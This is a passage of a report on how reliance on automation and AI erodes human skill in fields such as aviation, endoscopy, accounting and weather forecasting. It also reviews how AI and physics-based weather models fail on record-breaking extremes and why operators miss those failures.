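### Decay, missed learning and collective forgetting

Suppose an avalanche service adopts a model that simulates the layers in the snow, so its forecasters dig fewer pits to examine the layers for themselves. Three things can then go wrong.

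- **Decay:** a forecaster who has dug hundreds of pits becomes slower and less sure at judging a weak layer. A few weeks of digging would probably bring most of the skill back.
- **Missed learning:** a newcomer who has dug only a dozen pits never becomes good at it. A refresher course won't help, because there is nothing to refresh.
- **Collective forgetting:** the last people who knew why the service always dug on certain slopes after a cold, clear week have retired. Nobody can teach the method, and the remaining staff may not realise that there was one.

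Researchers need different evidence for decay, missed learning and collective forgetting. To measure decay, they have to test the same people before and after they stop practising. To measure missed learning, they have to compare people who learned with and without the machine. Collective forgetting may stay hidden until the machine is gone. Most available measurements are of decay, but the other two are probably greater risks for services that plan to automate for decades.

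### What airline pilots kept and lost

Aviation has some of the best evidence on which skills last. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots' "hand-eye" skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had survived surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

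Airline pilots still fly, but they let automation do much of the flying. To find out whether this has the same effect as stopping, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

The first tests measured hand-eye skill. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display telling them how to move the controls, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying without any of these aids, but the group still did fairly well. They strayed from the assigned course in one of 48 cases when flying an arrival on basic instruments. They had more trouble with speed, particularly when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

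The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen could still tune in a beacon. But four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next.

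The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers disabled the automatic warnings and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest.

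Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that anyone had got worse. They also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without the computer. The conditions were harder than on a real flight, because most of the pilots had never flown to the airport and the copilot, who was working for the researchers, didn't volunteer help or point out mistakes.

Every couple of minutes, Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skill, while those who "set it and forget it" lose it. This would support the managers who think forecasters can stay skilled by examining a forecast instead of making it, provided they really do examine it. But the result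 is only a hint because the sample was small, and people who find navigation hard may also be the ones who lose concentration.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a less reassuring result from 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach manually. The researchers concluded that automation erodes fine motor skill. This may be compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in service. A pilot's flying can get noticeably rougher long before errors reach 300 feet. Bainbridge had predicted that the fine adjustments would deteriorate first.

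In a more recent study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues examined which cognitive skills fade. They compared three groups of eight pilots in Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 simulators. One group was flying regularly, one had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and one 12 to 24 months earlier. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

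Pilots' knowledge of the automation, such as how the flight management system and the autopilot's modes work together, seemed to fade most. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the system to find it on. They still remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the basic principles of engines and flight controls. Among the cognitive skills, collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more fragile than predicting, planning and communicating. Of the eleven pilots who came back five months later, five agreed to a request from air traffic control for a faster climb, and three of those five got the required rate wrong.

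The pilots' ability to predict held up, but this offers little reassurance about forecasting, because predicting an aircraft's descent over the next few minutes is very different from predicting tomorrow's weather. Each group also had only four pilots for each type of aircraft, and the study tested time away from flying, not the use of automation. The most useful result for other researchers may be that half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, with no difference between the groups. If Lubold and colleagues had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have blamed these errors on fading skill.

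Pilots sometimes misjudged their own performance. One who had been away for more than a year realised that they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". A service therefore can't rely on asking its forecasters whether they could still manage without the guidance.

Together, the pilot studies suggest that well-learned physical skills last longest and that recalling, tracking, estimating and diagnosing need more regular practice. Forecasters do very little with their hands, so almost all the skills they need during an outage are ones that need this regular practice.

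### Students with a slide rule and a tablet

The studies of pilots compare people who differed in many ways. Volz (2018) ran an experiment on cognitive skill, randomly assigning people to work with or without automation. Her subjects were 59 students with no experience of planning flights. They learned to work out headings, speeds and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots, and practised until they passed a test without a mistake. They then came back every two weeks for five trials, and 46 completed them all.

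One group always used the slide rule. A second alternated between the slide rule and a tablet that did the calculations. The third used the slide rule in the first trial, the tablet in the next three and the slide rule again in the last. In the first trial, the three groups' average scores ranged from 70% to 83% correct. The table shows the results of the later trials.

| Group | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
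|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slide rule | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Mostly tablet | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

The third group scored by far the best while it had the tablet, so a manager who saw only those scores would miss its loss of skill. In the last trial, without the tablet, its slide-rule score was 40 percentage points lower than in the first, compared with a 20-point drop for the group that always used the slide rule. The tablet group also found the last trial harder, rating its workload at 5.7, compared with 2.6 for the slide-rule group.

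Scores seem to have fallen further the longer the students went without the slide rule. When they used it for the second time, they scored 53% after two weeks, 45% after four and 37% after eight. Solving the same kinds of problem with the tablet apparently did nothing to maintain the skill.

The experiment doesn't show that using the tablet was worse than doing nothing, because Volz had no group that stayed at home for eight weeks. The evidence for an effect is also fairly weak. The difference between the falls of 40 and 20 points only just reached statistical significance, and the groups' scores in the last trial did not differ significantly.

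The slide-rule group used the tool in every trial but never got back to its first score. Volz deliberately gave no feedback after each trial, so the students couldn't find out what they were doing wrong. Practice without feedback kept their performance steady at about half marks but didn't improve it. They were also beginners who had had only one training session, and Volz notes that trained pilots would be better at such problems. Someone who has done a task for twenty years may forget it much more slowly.

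### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

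The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the software (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

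But other explanations are possible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

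Osmani's figure also gives reason to doubt that the doctors lost their skill. If they did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without AI, they were still working unaided nearly half the time, and it would be surprising if experienced doctors who practised that much lost the ability to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and looked less carefully when it was off. Similarly, the forecasters in Snellman's region had probably kept their ability but stopped applying it. Patients are no better off either way, but a doctor can change a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

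A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
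|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They seemed to keep part of this gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Those who did the fewest colonoscopies in the last phase had found fewer polyps than average from the start, so their smaller share of the procedures raised the group's rate. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep finding more polyps without it, but found neither learning nor deskilling.

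This study is better evidence than the Polish one because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. It still doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. A doctor could also have done worse in the first twenty colonoscopies and recovered by the hundredth, and the average would not show it. Since the software didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it.

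The Polish and Norwegian results could differ because of how the doctors worked. In Poland they alternated between colonoscopies with and without AI, while in Norway the AI had been removed and the doctors knew they had to find the polyps themselves. If so, a forecast office where the guidance is usually excellent but occasionally missing is closer to the Polish case.

### An accounting firm without its software

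The clearest example of collective forgetting comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which studied a firm whose software had carried out one accounting process automatically for years. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, neither its accountants nor the firm as a whole could still perform the process. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the old software handled fixed assets, meaning long-lived property such as machines and buildings.

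The 2023 paper explains the loss as a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became more complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, put less effort into maintaining their own competence, and checked the output less carefully. This eroded their skill, which made them rely on the software even more. One accountant said that when a task is automated, people don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things". Staff and managers may not notice the loss while the software works.

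The study covers one firm, and the researchers reconstructed how the skill was lost instead of testing the accountants over the years, so it can't give a rate of forgetting. They checked their explanation with other professional accountants, which makes it more plausible but doesn't prove what caused the loss. The case does show that an organisation can lose the ability to do a task that its software still completes successfully every month.

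Forecasting services could lose methods in the same way. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology preserved its forecasters' technique for correcting mountain winds by writing it into software, but a newcomer sees only the finished wind forecast. If a later upgrade drops the correction by mistake, someone has to remember that high peaks need it.

### Skills worth losing and tools that teach

Some skills can be lost without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that organisations have to let obsolete skills erode to benefit from technology, and that maintaining those skills takes time away from learning new ones. Weather forecasters, for example, have no need to practise calculating MOS regressions by hand. Losing a skill matters when people are still responsible for a task they no longer understand.

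A harder case is a skill that people need only because learning it teaches them another. The pilots Volz interviewed used automation for exact calculations but also made their own rough estimates to check whether the answers looked right. They thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand first, because this taught pilots to estimate and to notice a wrong number. Volz's experiment didn't test this belief. If the pilots are right, a service shouldn't drop a routine task from training just because a machine does it better.

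There is also good evidence that tools don't always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem solving. Another analysis pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This result is less persuasive than the classroom ones, because people with healthy minds are also more likely to take up new technology. There is also some evidence of the opposite pattern with satellite navigation, where habitual users had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

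Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might not match the calculator's good record because it can produce the whole answer, whereas a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate. Weather guidance gives the forecaster a complete forecast, so in this respect it is more like generative AI.

A tool's effect on learning seems to depend heavily on how it helps. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. School mathematics is very different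 from forecasting, but this was a randomised comparison of people who were still learning, whereas the pilot and colonoscopy studies covered experts.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later, independent work of six endoscopists. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. With so few people, one or two unusually talented trainees could produce this result. The finding fits the idea that software that points at polyps can teach beginners what polyps look like, although the inexperienced Norwegians showed no lasting gain.

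### The case for forecasters

None of these measurements comes from a forecast office, so applying them to weather, river or avalanche forecasters is an argument by analogy. Experienced forecasters' own accounts are consistent with the measurements.

In the book review *Minding the Weather*, retired Canadian forecaster Patrick McCarthy describes Project Phoenix, an experiment he co-founded at Canada's weather service. The project found that forecasters had become so dependent on weather models that their performance suffered. McCarthy reports that after new training they balanced their own judgment with the models better and their performance improved, but the review gives no scores. As with the Polish doctors, the forecasters may have recovered a faded skill or started using one they had never lost.

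The book under review, by Robert Hoffman and four colleagues, is more concerned with skills that forecasters never learn. They argue that forecasters who lean on models and rules of thumb stunt their own professional growth. Experts, by contrast, remember a large number of past cases, including their own failures. A forecaster who seldom departs from the guidance will have few failures of their own to remember, though they will see plenty of the model's.

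Unlike Volz's students, who never found out which answers were wrong, forecasters find out the next day whether a forecast was right. Even a forecaster who only watches can therefore learn where the model tends to fail, which may slow the loss of skill considerably. But forecasters who don't write down their own forecast can compare the outcome only with the model's, so they can't tell how good their own would have been.

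## How forecasting models fail in service

Engineers usually sort failures by cause, such as a burnt-out circuit, a blocked gauge or a software bug. Forecasters often can't see the cause, so it is more useful for them to sort failures by what appears on the screen: no output, output that is plainly wrong, or output that is wrong but looks normal.

The same fault can make a model fail in different ways. If a rain gauge stops transmitting, the river model may fail to run, predict a water level below the river bed, or treat the missing data as dry weather and predict that the river will fall gently. Only the last failure gives the forecaster no reason to check, because the prediction looks plausible.

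### No output

In June 2024 the network failed at the Maryland building that houses several US national forecasting centres. The National Weather Service's message *Severe Network Instability at NCWCP* (2024), sent on the morning of 25 June, reported that programs for issuing warnings and for accessing model output and observations were down or degraded. It gave no estimate of when they would return. A day later, forecasters at the national centres were still not receiving all their data, according to the agency's *NCWCP Network and Data Center Recovery* (2024).

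A network failure is worse for a forecaster than the loss of a computer, because it can cut off both guidance and observations. In 1999 a fire, and the chemicals used to put it out, damaged the Weather Service's forecasting supercomputer beyond repair. Forecasters still had guidance because two smaller machines kept running models and the service could also use output from a Colorado laboratory, the Air Force and the Navy, according to Nextgov's *NWS forecasting hampered after supercomputer fire* (1999).

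Automatic backups may also start only when the main system fails completely. On 2 April 2024, during an outbreak of severe weather, a faulty circuit interrupted the Weather Service's data for about six hours. The system should have switched to its backup automatically but did not, because the circuit failed only intermittently, as Government Executive's *National Weather Service says partial circuit failure caused network outage* (2024) reports.

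Most outages are mild. When a hardware fault hit the supercomputer on 6 May 2026, staff reran the affected jobs and expected only minor delays, according to the National Weather Service's *Production Model Delays* (2026). Forecasters can usually fall back on an earlier run. Using yesterday's run reduces accuracy by about one lead day, which is tolerable for a temperature forecast several days ahead, but that run can't help with a thunderstorm that formed twenty minutes ago.

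An outage can be hard to notice because the screen doesn't always go blank. The message of 26 June 2024 described several services as degraded because various datasets were not updating. A map that stopped updating six hours ago looks the same as a current one, apart from the time printed on it. Software can check that time more reliably than a busy person. During another American outage, in April 2024, some of the automated systems run by OptiRTC, a stormwater-control company, moved to their fail-safe positions because their forecasts were out of date.

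Problems can also start before a model runs, when observations are missing. During a failure in March 2021, the Weather Service's supercomputer stopped taking in data from outside partners, according to Route Fifty's *Bandwidth issues haunt National Weather Service* (2021). A model can often run without some of its observations, and the finished map may not show that they were missing.

### Output that is plainly wrong

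In April 2026 someone appears to have tampered with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Gamblers on the website Polymarket were betting on the city's daily high, and the airport's reading decided who won. DL News reports that the reading shot up and quickly fell back on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On the 15th it rose higher than anywhere else in Paris, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one user who had bet on a high of 22°C collected $21,398. Météo-France examined the sensor data, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

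A meteorologist could recognise that the reading was wrong, but only if they looked at it. Air doesn't normally warm sharply in the evening and cool again at once, and the rest of the city showed no such rise. Any response to the first spike didn't prevent a second one nine days later.

The false readings probably did little harm to the weather forecast, because data assimilation gives little weight to a single reading that doesn't match those nearby. A system that corrects one airport's forecast using only that airport's readings would be more vulnerable to such errors.

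The same defence would be much weaker if someone raised the readings at fifty stations by half a degree each, because each reading would be consistent with those nearby and none would look odd. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. In Australia, badly placed anemometers biased the wind guidance until verification exposed them.

### Output that looks normal

On 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all passed their local heat records for 1979–2017. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* examines the forecasts for that day. Four and a half days ahead, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave much the same forecast for London as two AI ensembles. As the day approached, the 50 ECMWF runs converged below the temperature London reached. Every run was too low at both 36 and 12 hours ahead.

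A forecaster normally takes a narrowing ensemble as a sign that the outcome is becoming more certain, but here the ensemble narrowed around the wrong answer. The output had no obvious flaw, because nothing was missing and a hot but unexceptional July day is a reasonable forecast. British forecasters had other models, and services usually correct the raw ensemble for its known biases, so the case doesn't show that anyone was misled. Similar misses were common in 2022, when 39–45% of record high temperatures across the world's land areas, depending on the lead time, were higher than every run in this ensemble had predicted.

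Checking a model's forecasts one location at a time can miss some errors. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes an AI model of weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. Its forecasts were good at each gauge, but its predictions of how sea levels at the gauges would rise and fall together were worse than random draws from past data. Such an error would matter to an agency with one set of mobile pumps for two towns, which needs to know the chance that both will flood in the same week.

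### AI models outside their training data

AI weather models can produce normal-looking errors of this kind in extreme weather, for two different reasons.

The simpler one is averaging. Many AI models learn by minimising squared error, so on the sea-breeze day that could reach either 38°C or 44°C, they should forecast the average, 41°C. The models are working as trained, but a forecaster who takes 41°C for the most likely temperature will be unprepared for 44°C.

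The other reason is that a model trained only on past weather may be unable to produce weather outside the range of its records. The physical equations don't have this limit, although physics-based models have other faults, such as coarse resolution.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that each produce a single forecast and were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They counted a record whenever the weather at a grid point exceeded the 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though a single heatwave can set records at thousands of neighbouring points.

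Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model at most lead times. In record-breaking weather, however, the physics-based model beat all three AI models at nearly every lead time. Its lead was largest at short range, when weather services decide whether to issue warnings. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, so they were largest in the most dangerous weather. Their forecasts seemed to have a soft cap near the previous record.

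*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* disputes what this comparison proves. A single physics-based run represents one possible outcome, so it isn't pulled towards the average and will look better whenever the analyst scores only days that turned out extreme. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection and also scored the cases in which both a version of GraphCast and the physics-based model forecast a record. The physics-based model still did better in those cases.

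*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) further supports the objection. It scores how much information each forecast contains after statistical recalibration with hindsight. On this test GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. The two findings are compatible because a model whose extreme forecasts are always too mild can still rank the days correctly. People who use its forecasts can correct for much of this fault, but only if they know about it.

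Newer AI models produce ensembles instead of a single averaged forecast, and they do much better. In three-day forecasts of record heat in 2022, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Only 9–17% of the records exceeded every WeatherNext 2 run, and 11–21% exceeded every WeatherGen run.

These figures use ECMWF's own analysis as the truth. The AI models lost much of their advantage when scored against ERA5, because the two datasets often disagree about where a record occurred. Weather stations provide a more independent check. The AI ensembles again did better when scored against almost 5,800 stations, but 50–52% of station records were still above every run, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a grid cell covers many square kilometres and a thermometer measures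 one spot.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

Records in the real atmosphere can't isolate extrapolation, because each heatwave differs from the last in many ways. A cleaner test is to hide strong storms from a model and then ask it to forecast one, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

Researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI model, on ERA5 data after removing every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Tropical cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version on the same amount of data with the strong storms left in. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell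 below 970 hPa.

The control version forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, it would have predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down, an error that a forecaster can see.

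The two versions were equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so a service that relied on its usual verification would not have noticed that one of them failed on the worst hurricanes. Checking whether the forecast obeyed the laws of physics wouldn't have helped much either, because the forecast wind and pressure near the storm's centre didn't balance properly even in the version trained on all the data.

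But when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from the other ocean. The same ability may explain why GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast the Dubai rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the region's maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere in the world. A global AI model is therefore less likely to fail on a local record than on weather that has no close counterpart anywhere.

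FourCastNet is an old model by late-2026 standards. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested newer ones on real cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in those winds stayed below 10%. Chalumeau and colleagues didn't remove strong storms from the training data, so their results can't show whether the newer models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

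Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025). Technology companies have not released some of the most recent models, Zhang told Physics World, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether those models share this weakness.

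### When several models agree

A forecaster who doubts one model will naturally look at others. Five models all predicting 38°C would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose each model misses one record in four. All five would miss the same record about one time in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but one time in four if they had exactly the same blind spot.

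*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to err on the same record-breaking events, and suggested that biases in the shared training data might be the cause.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ equally accurate forecasts have errors with correlation $\rho$ between every pair, their average is only as good as the average of

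$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.8. One of those models and a single equally accurate, fully independent one would have an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 2, so the second opinion would be worth more than the other nine models.

A physics-based model is a more independent check on an AI model, but not a fully independent one, because both usually start from an analysis based partly on the same observations. If a satellite instrument drifts and the assimilation system accepts its readings, every forecast that starts from that analysis is affected by the error. *WP-MIP* (2026) compared models from several centres and found that all the physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis instead of their own. The German model's average error became indistinguishable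 from that of ECMWF's model. Sharing the best analysis makes forecasts more accurate but less useful as checks on one another.

The runs of a single ensemble are an even weaker check, because they share a model as well as most of their observations. The 50 runs that were too low for London provided little more evidence than a single run would have.

Verification can also miss a model's errors when it uses the data the model was trained on. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. If a service scores an AI model trained on ERA5 against ERA5, the model can get a good score for forecasting winds that are too weak.

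Related models can still be useful checks. ECMWF has tested a hybrid that steers its physics-based model towards an AI forecast. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that the hybrid and ECMWF's operational AI model had a similar number of very poor six-day forecasts, but not always on the same dates. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that combining an AI ensemble with the Met Office's physics-based one for sites in the UK brought the largest gains where the two made different kinds of error.

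### What a forecaster needs to catch each failure

Forecasters need four things to catch these failures, but they use them differently in each case.

| | No output | Plainly wrong output | Output that looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw observations** | A feed that doesn't use the failed network | Readings from nearby stations | Current readings beside the model's values for the same hour |
| **Independent model** | One that runs at another site | One that didn't use the suspect reading | One with different training data and, ideally, a different analysis |
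| **Known weaknesses** | Which displays keep showing old data | Which sensors and situations produce nonsense | Where the model is usually too mild, too slow or too certain |
| **Time** | Enough to build a forecast without guidance | A minute to compare and discard | Enough to form an expectation before looking at the guidance |

A service planning its backups can easily overlook the need for a separate data feed. NOAA's *Rapid Update Cycle backup procedures*, an archived page about an older short-range model, describes a good arrangement in which a laboratory in Colorado ran a copy of the model on its own processors and with its own source of observations. A failure in the main data feed wouldn't necessarily have stopped both copies.

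Observations are the best way to catch a plausible-looking error in a forecast for the next few hours. If the guidance has 31°C for ten in the morning and three towns are already at 33°C, the forecast maximum is probably too low. Forecasters can't yet check a five-day forecast against observations, so they have to rely on an independent model and on knowing the guidance's faults.

Two models with different faults can be more informative together than either is alone. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that AI models predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. High-resolution physics-based models gave a better indication of how sharp the change would be. A forecaster who knew both weaknesses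 could have taken the arrival time from the AI models and the severity from the high-resolution ones.

A known weakness doesn't justify making the same correction every day. ECMWF's raw ensemble underpredicted record heat, and a standard statistical correction cut the share of records that fell above the ensemble's range from 39–45% to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied. To do better, a forecaster has to work out which hot days will be exceptional.

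Catching a forecast that looks plausible but is wrong takes time, which a highly automated arrangement may not allow. A river forecaster with 80 gauges and 45 seconds for each could spot a blank panel or a predicted water level below the riverbed, but would hardly have time to compare the upstream readings, open a second model and decide that an ordinary-looking crest was half a metre too low.

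## Whether operators notice a failure and take over

A river forecaster with 45 seconds for each gauge has no time to catch a plausible error. But people with time to spare also miss errors, and so do people who have kept their skills. NASA slides on why people cope badly when automation fails list deskilling separately from failing to notice a problem and failing to understand it. Practice can preserve a forecaster's ability to predict a flood by hand, but they will use that ability only if they realise the guidance is wrong.

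### From the first sign to a new forecast

In the earlier example of the small town, the software has wrongly forecast that the river will stay below the first houses. The forecaster who supervises the town's gauge and 79 others has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to overrule the software, work out what the river is doing, and then correct the forecast and warn the town.

At first, the gap between the river and the model is too small for the software's map to flag. A forecaster who takes the empty map to mean that all is well, despite readings that suggest otherwise, makes an omission error. This is the form of automation bias in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman reviewed the research for nuclear plants in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (2015) and concluded that the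 more reliable the automation is, the less likely operators are to recognise a failure. Operators are also less likely to monitor reliable automation when they have a lot of other work.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft fairly steady against the uneven thrust, and the crew did not see how close the autopilot was to its limit. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

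Model failures are hard to diagnose because most strange readings have a harmless cause. If the model has been right for months, a forecaster who sees a gap between the forecast and the gauge reading will probably suspect debris at the gauge before the model. A busy forecaster may accept that explanation without looking upstream.

A forecaster who suspects that the model is wrong still has good reason to hesitate. Suppose that 10 of every 2,000 forecasts are badly wrong, and that nine of those ten show a suspicious gap. If 5% of the good forecasts also show a gap, there will be about 100 false signs, and only about one gap in twelve will mean that the forecast is bad. Ignoring any single gap is therefore usually right. If the upstream gauge gives a second, independent sign that is equally informative, the chance that the forecast is bad rises to about 62%. The second check is very useful,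 but a forecaster who has learned that gaps are usually harmless has little reason to make it. Snellman's incentives also apply, since forecasters who depart from the guidance can expect criticism if they turn out to be wrong.

A forecaster who steps in at ten o'clock has to catch up on four hours of rain and river levels before correcting the soil moisture, rerunning the model and calling the town. Bainbridge's operators came in early to build up this kind of knowledge of recent conditions. If a faulty rainfall feed caused the error, it will also affect many other gauges, and the forecaster will have dozens of forecasts to correct at once.

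### People who checked and still missed the error

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to tell people to check the automation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how well this works. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while also doing two smaller tasks.

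One group of 14 students worked without help throughout. The other three had an automated aid for part of the experiment. One group's aid gave only a diagnosis, another's also recommended what to do, and the third's also carried out its recommendations once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

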